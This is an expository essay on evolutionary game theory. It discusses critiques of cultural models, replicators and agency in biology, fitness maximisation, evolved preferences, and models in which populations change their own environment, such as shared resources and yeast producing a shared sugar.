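Experimenters can make money the payoff, but it's less clear what the payoff is for shaking hands or dividing an inheritance equally. J. McKenzie Alexander, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on evolutionary game theory, notes that many cultural models measure payoffs in something that everyone wants more of and that can be meaningfully compared between people, such as money or land. Many customs can't be modelled this way. Modellers can't simply use classical utility instead, because it assumes that people are highly rational, an assumption the theory is meant to avoid.

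If modelers define fitness as whatever makes people adopt a custom, then "fitter customs spread" is true by definition. Suppose families copy lavish weddings because they admire the hosts, even though the weddings leave the hosts poorer. A model with money as the payoff would predict that the custom declines, while one with admiration as the payoff would predict that it spreads. Testing the second model requires a measure of admiration other than the number of lavish weddings.

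A more promising answer is to measure the rates at which people switch strategies, then use them to work out how the population will move without a general theory of fitness. Wang and colleagues did this and found no significant relation between the payoff for a win and the speed of the cycles. Under the usual replicator dynamics, a larger payoff would make the cycles faster. However, rates measured in one setting may not apply in another.

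Some predictions also require very little information about fitness. In Hawk-Dove, as long as Hawk is the better reply to Dove and Dove is the better reply to Hawk, a single population will settle into a mix of the two, while two populations playing against each other will split, one becoming all Hawk and the other all Dove. Exact fitness values are needed only to predict the share of Hawks in the mix.

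### A possible history or the actual one?

Alexander's other main objection is that the models may be irrelevant to explaining social norms. A norm's origin is a particular historical event, so finding out what happened is a job for historians, archaeologists and other researchers. A model might rule out some histories, but it will usually leave several, and a modeller can get almost any result by adjusting the dynamics and the starting point. If the aim is instead to explain why a norm persists, people usually don't need a model to see that it does. Defenders sometimes reply that the models show how a norm could have arisen, but Alexander answers that we already knew this was possible, because the norm exists.

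That answer isn't enough when the doubt is about a particular mechanism. Maynard Smith and Price answered such a doubt about restrained fighting. Language raises a similar puzzle, because people who had no language couldn't have discussed what their words should mean. In a signalling game based on work by the philosopher David Lewis, a sender sees which of two situations holds and sends one of two signals. A receiver then acts, and both earn 1 if the act suits the situation. In a version with four strategies, the replicator dynamics lead almost every starting mix to a shared code, without any prior agreement. With more situations and signals, though, populations often get stuck using one signal for several situations.

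Observing that a norm has lasted also doesn't show what would end it. A model can predict that, and experimenters can test the prediction. Oprea and colleagues changed only who played whom, and the same people moved from a mix towards a split. The result partly answers the complaint about adjusting the dynamics, because the model makes the same prediction for every process in which strategies with higher payoffs displace those with lower payoffs. It doesn't resolve the problem of the starting point, which decided the outcome in the median-effort game.

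The lizard model is a good example of one that does more than describe a possibility, because data could contradict it. Researchers estimated its payoffs in the field, and later data on genes and colour frequencies showed that its assumption about inheritance was wrong.

Skyrms's account of fairness hasn't reached this standard, because its results depend on assumptions about the starting mix of strategies and how individuals are matched. Showing that fairness actually arose this way would require evidence of how people bargained, whom they met and whom they copied when the norm began, and much of that evidence may be lost. Even a confirmed history wouldn't by itself show that people ought to divide things equally. Alexander thinks the models can support such conclusions because they openly assume a standard of rational self-interest, but someone who rejects that standard has no reason to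 accept the conclusions.

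## If the population does the selecting, where is the agent?

In classical game theory, a single deliberating player makes the choice, receives the payoff and remains the same person throughout. In a population model, animals receive the payoffs, inherited rules persist and spread, and selection resembles choosing. Biologists still talk about what animals are "trying" to do, and Richard Dawkins called genes selfish. Different writers have treated the gene, the organism or the group as the player, and some would say there is no player.

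### What gets copied and what does the fighting

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Dawkins argued that selection works for the benefit of whatever is copied over many generations, which he called a replicator. A stag dies, and sexual reproduction breaks up its combination of genes, but copies of a single gene can last for thousands of generations. Dawkins later called an organism like the stag a vehicle, because it carries the genes and its success determines how many copies they leave. The philosopher David Hull preferred "interactor", which makes the organism sound less passive. An interactor deals with its surroundings as a single unit, and this causes some replicators to leave more copies than others.

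In Hawk-Dove, the animal is the interactor and the inherited rule, or strategy, is the replicator. The animal inherits the strategy rather than a particular action. If the strategy is to randomize, the animal may play Hawk although its direct ancestors only ever played Dove, as Okasha (2022) points out in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*.

A rule can spread without benefiting those who follow it. In the earlier example, lavish weddings become more common while their hosts get poorer, so if anything benefits, it is the custom.

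In the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta*, workers with one genotype at the gene Gp-9 recognise queens with another, probably by smell, and behead them. One can describe this as a gene variant getting rid of its competitor. Wilson, in a review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, replies that killing queens is also something whole ants do, and that biologists should switch to the gene's point of view only when they have to.

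Birch (2019), in another review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, thinks that genes make less convincing agents than organisms do. A flexible animal faces something like a choice between options. With genes, one variant becomes more common than the others, without any gene trying out variants of itself and keeping the best. Biologists picture this as a choice because a choice is easier to imagine.

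### Does selection need replicators?

In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), Godfrey-Smith found counterexamples to the standard short summaries of natural selection, which mention heredity and differences in fitness. In a 2009 book he argued that selection doesn't need replicators, because it is enough for offspring to resemble their parents more than other members of the population. Suppose taller people have more children, so that the average child's parents are 2 cm taller than the population average. If children inherit half of that difference, the next generation is 1 cm taller on average, although nobody's height has been copied.

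Defenders of replicators answer that the genes behind height are still copied very accurately, and that complex adaptations depend on this accuracy. If children were a blend of their parents, random mating would halve the variation in each generation, and selection would soon have little variation left to act on. This is a good reason to think replicators matter for evolving an eye or an antler, but it doesn't show that selection requires them.

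The replicator dynamics assume exact copying. That is reasonable for a simple inherited rule but less so for customs, which people often change as they adopt them. Models with copying errors relax the assumption, but they still treat strategies as separate types.

### Selection as an agent, organisms as agents

Okasha's 2018 book separates two habits that are easy to confuse. One is treating an organism as an agent that pursues a goal, usually its own fitness. The other is treating natural selection itself as an agent, as when people say that nature "chooses" the best traits. In *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, Veit (2021) agrees that the second habit probably does more harm than good. Paternotte (2020) similarly distinguishes the question of whether selection maximises something from the question of whether it produces individuals who act as if they were maximising something.

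Treating an organism as an agent makes sense only if it has what Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) gives examples of organisms that partly lack this unity. Some male fruit flies carry an X chromosome that destroys sperm carrying a Y. These males produce far fewer working sperm, which is bad for the fly but good for the X chromosome. Ants infected with a liver fluke climb to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamp themselves there, where a sheep may eat them. The fluke needs to get into a sheep, and the ant gains nothing. A biologist who treated the fly or the ant as fully unified would misunderstand what it was doing.

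Wilson objects that conflict between genes is so common that hardly any organism would pass a strict version of this test. People have conflicting aims too, and we still treat them as agents. Okasha himself describes the flies and ants as only partly disunified, so the condition seems to be a matter of degree. It explains why treating a stag as an agent works better than treating a herd as one, but it doesn't provide a clear cutoff.

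### Selection can lower the average

Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a population climbing a hill whose height is average fitness. If this were always true, one could at least say that selection acts as though it were trying to maximize something.

In Hawk-Dove, a population with a share h of Hawks earns 2 − 5h² on average, which is highest when there are no Hawks. Selection instead brings the share to 40%, where the average payoff is 1.2, whether the population starts above or below that share. The average falls from 1.95 if the population starts with 10% Hawks and rises from −2.05 if it starts with 90%.

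R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of 1930 seems to contradict this, since it relates the increase in fitness to the variation in fitness, which can't be negative. On the modern reading, the theorem covers only part of the change in fitness. The change in average payoff under the replicator dynamics splits in a similar way. With 10% Hawks, Hawks have a higher payoff than Doves, and their spread raises the average at a rate of 0.2025, which equals the variance of the payoffs. But the extra Hawks also lower everyone's payoff, which reduces the average at a rate of 0.3375, for a net rate of −0.135.

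The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner has used Fisher's theorem to defend the idea of the organism as a fitness-maximizing agent. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch argues that the theorem doesn't establish any biologically significant maximization. The Hawk-Dove figures support him, because neither the individual animals nor the population end up with more of the part that always rises. Average fitness can fall even when animals don't affect one another, since offspring inherit new combinations of genes that may work less well together.

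### What could an organism be maximizing?

Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, considers falling average fitness irrelevant, because biologists who say that an eye or a mating call is optimal are comparing the forms that one individual could have, not whole populations.

Grafen tries to prove that selection justifies this way of thinking by linking two pieces of mathematics. The first is an optimization problem, which lists the forms an individual could take and gives each a score. The second is George Price's equation for the change in a gene's frequency. If transmission is fair, that change depends on whether individuals with more copies of the gene have more offspring than average. The link is that every individual has the highest-scoring form if and only if selection changes no gene frequencies and no available alternative could spread.

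In the simplest version, an individual's success depends only on its own form, which leaves out Hawk-Dove and every other game. Grafen extended the argument to social behaviour using inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. But *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization* finds that the maximized quantity can be identified with fitness only if the effects of different individuals' behaviour simply add up. In Hawk-Dove they don't, because switching from Dove to Hawk gains 2 against a Dove and loses 3 against a Hawk.

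A more modest answer is that each organism maximizes its own payoff given what the others are doing. Okasha and Birch both accept this for populations at a stable equilibrium. It is true of Hawk-Dove at 40% Hawks, but it is not very informative there, because every strategy earns the same payoff.

Even this answer fails away from equilibrium. While a population cycles in Rock-Paper-Scissors, many individuals at any moment are using a strategy that isn't the best reply. Okasha concludes that the strategies in such a cycle have no function, and uses the side-blotched lizards as an example. The later finding that many yellow males are doing the best they can without a territory makes the lizards a less clear case. In some models of continuous traits such as body size, selection brings a population to the value at which each individual's fitness is lowest, and the population then splits into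 two types.

Sometimes an organism looks irrational only because biologists have measured the wrong quantity. Birch's review discusses a choice between two gambles. Everyone who takes gamble A has 9 offspring in a good year and 1 in a bad year. Each individual who takes gamble B has 8 or 1, depending on its own coin toss. A averages 5 offspring and B 4.5, and A gives more than B if things go well and the same if they go badly. But over one good year and one bad year, the A-takers multiply by 9 and the B-takers by about 20, so selection favours B. Birch describes this as a conflict of interest between the gene and the organism.

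Grafen, in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999), proposes avoiding the conflict by counting offspring as a share of the next generation, so that one born in a bad year, when there are few others, is worth more. His argument assumes that mutations can produce every mixture of the available behaviours. In this example, selection would then settle on taking A one time in seven. The population averages about 5.1 offspring in good years and 4 in bad ones, and both gambles give the same expected share of the next generation. Each individual is therefore maximizing its expected share, though again only in the sense that nothing else would do better.

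### Groups that behave like individuals

If a population of Doves averages a payoff of 2 and a mixed one averages 1.2, selection between populations should favour Doves. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, one all Doves and the other 40% Hawks, and that every animal has a base fitness of 10. The proportion of Hawks within each group stays the same, but the all-Dove group has more offspring, so the overall share of Hawks falls from 20% to 19.3% in one generation.

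The advantage is fragile, because a single Hawk can invade the Doves' group. A group can act like an agent only if something prevents this kind of competition among its members. Okasha therefore accepts groups as agents only in rare cases. One is a stag, which is a group of cells, and some insect colonies may be others.

Such groups have evolved. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), by Paul Rainey, describes how genes came together in chromosomes, single cells in bodies, and some animals in closely integrated societies. In each case, units that once reproduced independently came to depend on the reproduction of the whole. Whether something counts as an agent can therefore change over time, and the cells in a body are much closer to forming a single agent than Hawks and Doves in a field are.

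### Only a way of talking?

Godfrey-Smith accuses biologists who see goals and strategies everywhere of "Darwinian paranoia". Veit (2021) reports in *Agential thinking* that Daniel Dennett complained that the accusation was brilliant propaganda with neither good examples nor an extended argument behind it. Gardner defends agent talk by arguing that it is more important for scientific concepts to be useful than philosophically tidy.

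Desmond and Huneman suggest the more precise question of whether an explanation loses any power when we remove all mention of agency. The Hawk-Dove explanation loses none, because the population's path follows from the payoffs, the starting shares and the rule for change. Imagining an animal that looks for its best reply is a quick way to find the possible resting points, but it doesn't show whether the population will reach them. Sober compared deliberation with selection and showed that this method can also pick out the wrong resting points when individuals tend to meet others with the same strategy.

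Okasha argues that agent talk still adds something when biologists study a whole organism. Saying that a trait has a function describes only that trait, while saying that a swallow is trying to survive the winter implies that many of its traits work together. That is true of swallows, but it might have been false. Hawk-Dove models only one trait, so it can't show whether an organism's traits work together.

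### Choosers with evolved preferences

Selection could also act on what individuals want rather than directly on what they do. In the approach Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, individuals choose the best action by their own preferences, but material payoffs determine which preferences spread.

The two can differ in the small ultimatum game, where the proposer offers 2 or 1. A responder who resents low offers enough to refuse them gets 2 from any proposer who knows this, while one who cares only about money gets 1. Resentment therefore spreads, even though refusing an offer always costs the responder money. If proposers can't tell who is resentful, resentment brings no better offers and costs the responder 1 whenever the offer is low.

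Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that stability depends on whether people can see one another's preferences. If they can, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that it gives the highest payoff two people can get by using the same strategy. In Hawk-Dove this is the 2 that each Dove earns against another. The usual 40% mix isn't stable, because newcomers could play it against everyone else, play Dove among themselves, and come out ahead. But a peaceful population must also be willing to fight back. If its members gave way to anyone known to love fighting, such people would earn 4 from each of them.

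If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. A single Hawk-Dove population can then be stable only at 40% Hawk play, with an average payoff of 1.2, the same as if nobody were choosing.

In 2013 Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull combined hidden preferences with correlated matching. If r is the chance of meeting one's own type, the preferences that resist invasion give a weight of 1 − r to one's own payoff and a weight of r to what one would earn if the other person did the same. They call the second part Kantian, after Kant's rule that people should act as they could want everyone to act. Suppose r is 25% in Hawk-Dove and others play Hawk 24% of the time. Someone who plays Hawk one percentage point more often gains about 0.006 on the selfish part and loses about 0.006 on the Kantian part, so they stay at 24%. Selection produced the same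 figure earlier, when a quarter of each animal's opponents were relatives and everyone was a mixer. Unlike a purely selfish player at the 0.4 mix, this player has a reason not to choose another frequency.

*Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?* (Lehmann, Alger and Weibull, 2015) looked for a similar result in a population divided into many small local groups. It found no simple goal that individuals always appear to maximize, because a gene's success depends on its effects over several generations. When strategies have only small effects on fitness, however, individuals behave as if they cared about their own payoff, what the group would earn if everyone did the same, and doing better than their neighbours. Doing better than neighbours matters because neighbours' offspring compete for the same few places.

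How much weight each gets depends partly on how related neighbours are, which in turn depends on how often the young leave home. In one version of the model with ten adults in each group, relatedness is about 0.47 if a tenth of the young leave and 0.09 if half do.

Where these models have individuals choose, they bring back much of the deliberating player, including the assumption Mailath found hardest to defend, that people correctly expect what others will do. Modelers usually assume that people reach equilibrium quickly, before selection has time to change their preferences. In return, the models explain players' preferences, which classical theory takes as given.

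## What happens when strategies change their own payoffs?

In Hawk-Dove, the payoff table never changes. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets 4, however many Hawks there are and however long they have been around. That is reasonable if the prize is a patch of sunlight, but less reasonable if the prize is grass, which the winner eats. Overgrazing leaves less food for every animal, and may also change which behaviour has the highest payoff.

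In *The Durability of Public Goods Changes the Dynamics and Nature of Social Dilemmas* (2007), Brown and Taddei modelled shared goods that last, so that payoffs depend on past cooperators as well as present ones. They found that cooperation could then increase for a while even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Later models let the population and its surroundings change each other indefinitely.

### One cycle of depletion and recovery

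Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, added a second equation to the replicator dynamics, for a resource that everyone shares. Cooperators restore the resource and defectors deplete it. Its state n runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (rich), and the payoffs depend on it:

| Payoff to the strategy on the left | Rich, against a cooperator | Rich, against a defector | Depleted, against a cooperator | Depleted, against a defector |
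|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

When the resource is rich, this is the Prisoner's Dilemma from Axelrod's tournaments. When it is depleted, the two rows swap, so cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. Bacteria that release a useful enzyme may be in this position, because the enzyme is worth most to its producer when there is little of it around. (It is odd that two cooperators earn more when the resource is depleted, but only the difference between the strategies affects the dynamics, and the more general version of the model doesn't need this assumption.)

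Between the two extremes, each payoff is a weighted average. If x is the share of cooperators, they earn (1 + x)(1 − 2n) more than defectors, so they do better when n is below a half and worse when it is above. The two equations are

rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n)

rate of change of n = n(1 − n)[−1 + (1 + θ)x]

θ is the rate at which cooperators restore the resource, relative to the rate at which defectors deplete it. If θ is 2, the square bracket is 3x − 1, and the resource recovers only when cooperators make up more than one third of the population. The original equations also include a factor for the relative speed of the two processes, which is set to 1 here.

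Suppose the resource is at 10% and one third of the population cooperates. These are the four turning points of the cycle that follows:

| Share of cooperators | State of the resource | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, rising | 10%, its lowest | Cooperators keep spreading and the resource starts to recover |
| 82%, its highest | 50%, rising | Defecting now pays better, but the resource keeps recovering |
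| 33%, falling | 90%, its highest | There are too few cooperators to maintain the resource |
| 5%, its lowest | 50%, falling | Cooperating pays better again, but the resource keeps shrinking |

The population then returns to exactly where it started. As in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, a constant quantity keeps it on a closed loop. Here that quantity is n(1 − n) × x(1 − x) ÷ (1 + x)². Averaged over a cycle, the share of cooperators is one third and the resource is at a half. If both started at those values, they would stay there.

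### Collapse, a steady state or wider swings

The loops close only because the payoffs are symmetrical. In the general version, the outcome depends on four differences between payoffs, which Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, describe as incentives to lead or follow a change:

- The incentive to lead a gold rush is what the first defector gains by defecting when the resource is rich.
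- The incentive to follow a gold rush is what defecting gains when the resource is rich and everyone else already defects.
- The incentive to lead an environmental movement is what the first cooperator gains by cooperating when the resource is depleted.
- The incentive to follow an environmental movement is what cooperating gains when the resource is depleted and everyone else already cooperates.

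Weitz and colleagues assume that defecting always pays when the resource is rich, and work out what follows from each possible game in the depleted state:

| When the resource is depleted, cooperating pays | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Never | Collapse |
| Only if enough others cooperate | Collapse |
| Only if enough others defect | Collapse or a steady state |
| Always | A steady state, closed loops or ever wider swings |

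The second row is surprising because cooperators could restore a depleted resource. But once the resource is rich, defectors take over and deplete it again, and this time there are too few cooperators for cooperation to have a higher payoff than defection.

In the third row, the depleted game resembles Hawk-Dove and has a stable mix of cooperators and defectors. The resource recovers only if this mix contains enough cooperators. In one of the paper's examples, θ is 0.2, so recovery requires more than 83% cooperators. If a lone cooperator among defectors earns 4, the mix contains 75% cooperators and the resource collapses. If that cooperator earns 9, the mix would contain 89%, so the resource recovers, and the population settles at 83% cooperators with the resource at about 21%. Weitz and colleagues conclude that preventing collapse requires rewarding people who cooperate in a depleted environment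 while others defect.

In the last row, all four incentives are positive. The population settles down if the product of the two incentives to lead exceeds the product of the two incentives to follow. With one set of payoffs, these products are 2.85 and 1.5, and when θ is 2 the population spirals in to one third cooperators and a resource at about 40%. With another set, they are 0.125 and 0.375, and the swings keep growing. Strong incentives to follow make a behaviour more attractive as it spreads, so the population overshoots. In the original game both products are 2, so its loops neither shrink nor grow.

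Weitz and colleagues call the growing swings an "oscillating tragedy of the commons", after Garrett Hardin's 1968 account of herders who ruin a shared pasture. The population spends longer and longer near each extreme before moving to the next. The resource never disappears, because the equation lets it recover from any level above zero. A real fish stock that fell that low might not recover, so in practice this outcome could easily be another form of collapse.

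### How quickly the environment responds

In the model by Weitz and colleagues, how fast the resource changes relative to the strategies affects the population's path but not its outcome. Tilman and colleagues show that this is a special case. In the Weitz model, only the population's behavior changes the resource, so if the share of cooperators stayed fixed above the threshold, the resource would eventually reach its maximum. Many real resources also grow back or decay by themselves, and a fixed share of cooperators then leads to an intermediate level.

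For a pollutant that decays, the cleanliness of the environment, n, changes at the rate ε(x − n), where x is the share of people with low emissions and ε is the speed of the environment relative to that of the strategies. As before, cycles occur only if the incentives to follow outweigh the incentives to lead, but now the environment must also be slow enough.

In one example, the incentives to lead and follow a gold rush are 2 and 1, and those to lead and follow an environmental movement are 1 and 3. The rest point has about 58% low emitters, and it is stable if ε, the relative speed of the environment's response, is above about 0.065. Below that, the population settles into cycles of a fixed size. When the environment responds slowly, people react to conditions left by an earlier population rather than the present one, so they go on switching strategies for too long.

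In the simplest model of harvesting, fishing never produces cycles in which boats leave when stocks collapse and return when they recover. The gain from fishing harder depends on the size of the stock but not on what other boats are doing at that moment. A boat therefore has no more incentive to change its effort after others have done so than before, and the fleet settles at a mix of high and low effort. A fish price that falls as the catch rises doesn't produce cycles either, but cycles can occur if people get better at a way of fishing as it becomes more common.

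Tilman and colleagues expect cycles to be more likely between grasses and legumes. Legumes get nitrogen from bacteria in their roots, so they do well in poor soil, but some of the nitrogen leaks out and helps grasses take over. The leak is slow, and established plants usually spread more easily than the first invader, so both conditions for cycles may hold. Tilman and colleagues base this argument on general knowledge of plants and did not measure the incentives in a field.

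### When the population itself grows and shrinks

Payoffs can also change because the number of individuals changes. *Evolutionary games and population dynamics* (Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli, 2006) studies groups in which each member can contribute 1 to a common pool, which is multiplied by a fixed factor and shared equally among all members. If the factor is 2.76, a contributor gets back 1.38 from their own contribution in a group of two but only 0.35 in a group of eight. Contributing therefore brings a net gain only in small groups.

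When the population is sparse, groups are small and cooperators gain on defectors. Higher payoffs mean more births, so the population grows and groups get larger. Defectors then gain, payoffs fall and the population shrinks. The rule for sharing the pool never changes, so payoffs shift with population density, as they do with the resource in the other models.

Unlike in the replicator dynamics, the whole population can die out here. Adding the same amount to everyone's payoff doesn't change where the replicator dynamics lead, but in this model it can determine whether births keep up with deaths. EvoLudo's *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics* shows that the model reduces to the replicator dynamics if the death rate continually adjusts to keep the population density constant.

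With groups of up to eight, cooperators and defectors coexist from almost any starting point if the factor is 5, and the population dies out if it is 2.3. Hauert and colleagues missed the possibility of lasting cycles in their original analysis and added it in a correction the same year. The population cycles indefinitely only in a very narrow range just below a factor of 2.77. If the factor is slightly lower, the cycles grow until the population dies out.

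### Yeast that share sugar

Yeast cells can live on sucrose by making an enzyme that splits it into simpler sugars. About 99% of those sugars drift away to other cells, so a mutant that doesn't make the enzyme can live off its neighbours without the burden of producing it. The producer keeps the remaining 1%, which matters when there are few other producers nearby. Producers therefore do better than non-producers when producers are scarce, and worse when they are plentiful. Most theory had ignored the effect of these strategies on population size, according to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a commentary on the yeast experiments.

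Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations*, grew 60 mixed cultures with different starting densities and shares of producers, diluting each culture 667-fold into fresh medium every day. Density and the share of producers seemed to change erratically over the five days when plotted separately, but when plotted against each other they followed spirals towards a single point, at which 8.6% of the cells were producers. Cultures that started with too few cells died out, even though their share of producers was rising.

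Non-producers barely reduced the size of a population. Pure producers settled at about 59,600 cells per microlitre and mixed cultures at 57,800, only 3% fewer. But the mixed cultures were much more fragile:

| Treatment | Pure producers that survived | Mixed cultures that survived |
|---|---|---|
| One day of dilution by 32,000 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Sudden, lasting change from 667 to 1,739 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
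| The same change in two steps, ten days apart | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The difference comes from the number of producers. A mixed culture has only about 5,000 producers per microlitre, so after dilution by 32,000 a well contains roughly 30 of them, compared with about 370 in a pure culture. Thirty or so producers can't release enough sugar for the population to recover. If conditions worsen in steps, the share of producers has time to rise before the next step.

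Even with only six cultures per group, results of 6 to 0 and 6 to 1 are unlikely to be luck. The experiments are also good evidence for the feedback, because Sanchez and Gore had predicted the spirals and the zone of extinction from a model. They tested only dilution, though they expect changes in temperature or acidity to have similar effects. Measuring only population size would have shown almost no difference between the pure and mixed cultures before the shock.

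### Many small environments

A single shared resource is a simplification. Betz, Fu and Masuda (2026), in *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*, gave each link between two individuals its own state, rich or depleted. Links between cooperators tend to become rich, and those between defectors depleted. If everyone is linked to everyone else, the population may cycle, or end up all cooperators or all defectors depending on where it started. With the same payoffs but only a few links per individual, the population can instead settle at an intermediate level of cooperation.

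Other recent models differ in what responds to the strategies. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026), the risk of a shared disaster and the cost of helping to prevent it change along with the level of cooperation. *Cooperative environmental engineering via biofilm formation can stabilize consumer-resource systems* (2025) finds that microbes can stabilize the balance between themselves and the resource they consume by building a shared film.

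### What becomes of the ESS?

The ESS test compares payoffs from one table. When the table depends on the population, the obvious adjustment is to use the table that the residents produce. In the first game by Weitz and colleagues, a population of cooperators makes the resource rich, and a rare defector then earns 5 while the cooperators earn 3. A population of defectors exhausts the resource, and a rare cooperator then earns 1 while the defectors earn 0. Neither strategy resists invasion, because defecting is an ESS only when the resource is rich, and defectors deplete it, while cooperating is an ESS only when the resource is depleted, and cooperators restore it.

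A mix can be tested in a similar way, by freezing the table at the state where the population and the resource are both at rest. Borderline cases aside, a mix in the model by Weitz and colleagues attracts nearby states exactly when it passes the ESS test in the frozen table. In the pollutant example, the mix of 58% low emitters fails the test, because in the frozen table low emissions do better the more people choose them. But the mix is still stable if ε is above 0.065, because the environment then corrects each disturbance before it can grow. The ESS test misses this because it doesn't take into account how fast the population and the environment change.

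Holding the payoff table fixed also assumes that a rare mutant meets the same environment as the residents, which may be wrong when environments are local. In the network model by Betz and colleagues, a lone cooperator among defectors starts with links as the defectors left them, but its own behaviour then improves them. Whether it can invade depends partly on how fast the links improve.

Some theorists have extended the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). In *Adaptive Evolution of Cooperation through Darwinian Dynamics in Public Goods Games*, Deng and Chu (2011) let population sizes and strategies change together. They look for a coalition of strategies that resists invaders and that populations will approach by small steps. *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game via hawk–dove games* (2026) keeps Maynard Smith and Price's assumption of a uniform population that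 meets occasional mutants, but makes the payoffs depend on a second trait that also evolves, so selection can move a population from one kind of game to another.

### Who writes the law?

In these models the population can change its own payoffs, but the modeller still decides how the environment responds. That choice can matter as much as the payoffs. With the four incentives from the pollutant example, the equation used by Weitz and colleagues gives ever wider swings however fast the environment changes, whereas the equation for a decaying pollutant gives a steady state if the environment changes quickly and cycles of a fixed size if it changes slowly.

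Tilman and colleagues connect the two by imagining an environment made of many parts, such as individual fish that hide or come out depending on how their predators behave. If every fish switches at the same threshold, this gives the equation that Weitz and colleagues used. If the thresholds differ even a little, speed matters. Real fish almost certainly differ, so the independence from speed probably comes from assuming identical thresholds.

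The outcome also depends on the rule by which individuals switch strategy. *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022) finds that a different copying rule can produce cycles of a fixed size. *The madness of people* (2023) considers a case in which imitators always ruin the resource, and replaces them with people who choose between strategies by comparing current payoffs, with some error. People who choose almost at random still ruin it. As their choices become more accurate, the resource first survives at a steady level, then cycles, and collapses again when the choices are very accurate. Because these people respond only to current payoffs, greater accuracy makes them exploit the resource faster without helping them foresee what will happen to it.

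Researchers can sometimes measure how an environment responds instead of assuming it. Sanchez and Gore grew populations containing only producers from different starting densities and found that the producers multiplied slowly when sparse and quickly above a certain density. The researchers based their model on that pattern, but had to assume that non-producers follow a similar one.

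## What is lost without foresight, invention and one-off choices?

In the last of these resource models, people who chose more accurately between current payoffs ended up ruining their resource. A deliberating player could have looked ahead, and can also invent a strategy nobody has tried or make a decision that will never come up again. Theorists have tried to give populations some of these abilities, with mixed success.

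### A loss before the gain

Suppose everyone in a large population chooses low effort in the team-effort game with teams of two, and earns 3. A planner who could give orders might tell another tenth of the population to switch to high effort in each period:

| Share choosing high effort | High effort earns | Low effort earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 3 | 2.75 |
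| 30% | 1.5 | 3 | 2.55 |
| 60% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 80% | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The average payoff is below 3 for the first five periods, and the shortfall adds up to 1.75 per person. By the ninth period, the population has more than made up this loss. Selection never reaches that point, because when 10% of people have switched, they earn much less than the others and switch back.

Both kinds of naivety that Mailath describes can lower people's payoffs. If two people always work together and both choose low effort, one of them could switch to high effort and lose 3 for one round. A partner who responds to the previous round would then switch too, and both would earn 2 more than before in every later round. Someone who ignores their own effect on later play never tries this. People can also choose badly by ignoring that others are adjusting. When half a population plays Rock, Paper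 looks best, but if everyone therefore plays Paper, Scissors would have been better.

In a large population, though, even someone who understood the whole table would choose low effort, because one person can't change what the others do. The planner succeeds by directing other people as well as by looking ahead.

### Deviating on purpose

Most models of rare errors assume that people deviate by accident. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*, assume that people deviate only towards arrangements they would gain from if everyone adopted them. In one of their examples, two groups, say workers and employers, can settle on one of three contracts. The first gives a worker 5 and an employer 60, the second gives them 12 and 20, and the third 36 and 1. A worker and an employer who try to use different contracts get nothing.

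If deviations are accidental, the easiest way out of the first contract is for about 12% of employers to offer the third by mistake, although this would leave them with almost nothing. If deviations are deliberate, workers have to bring about the change themselves, and 75% of them must hold out for the second contract before employers do better by giving in. Employers can reverse the change if about 71% of them hold out for the first. The first contract is therefore slightly harder to leave, so if the two groups are equally large and deviations are very rare, they spend most of their time there, rather than at the second contract as they would with accidental deviations.

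This account of how a custom changes is more believable, but not very hopeful for the workers. If the groups differ in size, the outcome shifts in favour of the smaller one, because it is more likely to reach the necessary share by chance.

In the team-effort game, the same rule would reverse the usual prediction, because nobody at high effort would gain from a general move to low effort, so nobody would start one. But for a population of 100 to move from low effort to high, about sixty people still have to switch in the same period. If each switches with a probability of 1%, that happens about once in 10^92 periods.

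Naidu and colleagues describe the individuals in their model as "only minimally forward looking". They know which contract they would prefer, but don't work out what they will lose by holding out or whether it is likely to succeed. Newton (2008), in *Coalitional stochastic stability*, objects that even this much foresight fits badly with the individuals' otherwise short-sighted behaviour.

### Moving together

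Newton lets people change strategy jointly. In the usual models they err independently, so if each person errs 1% of the time, two people have a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing together, even when both would gain immediately. One person's harmful mistake is a hundred times as likely. Newton makes profitable joint moves more likely than harmful individual ones, and points out that people who gain from a joint move will probably repeat it. A population can then leave a poor equilibrium much sooner.

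The change also corrects some odd predictions. In one example, a man and several women negotiate over who will control the household after marriage. With ordinary random errors, the man's position gets worse as the number of women rises, although competition among them should help him. If joint moves have enough priority over individual errors, he gets the arrangement he wants.

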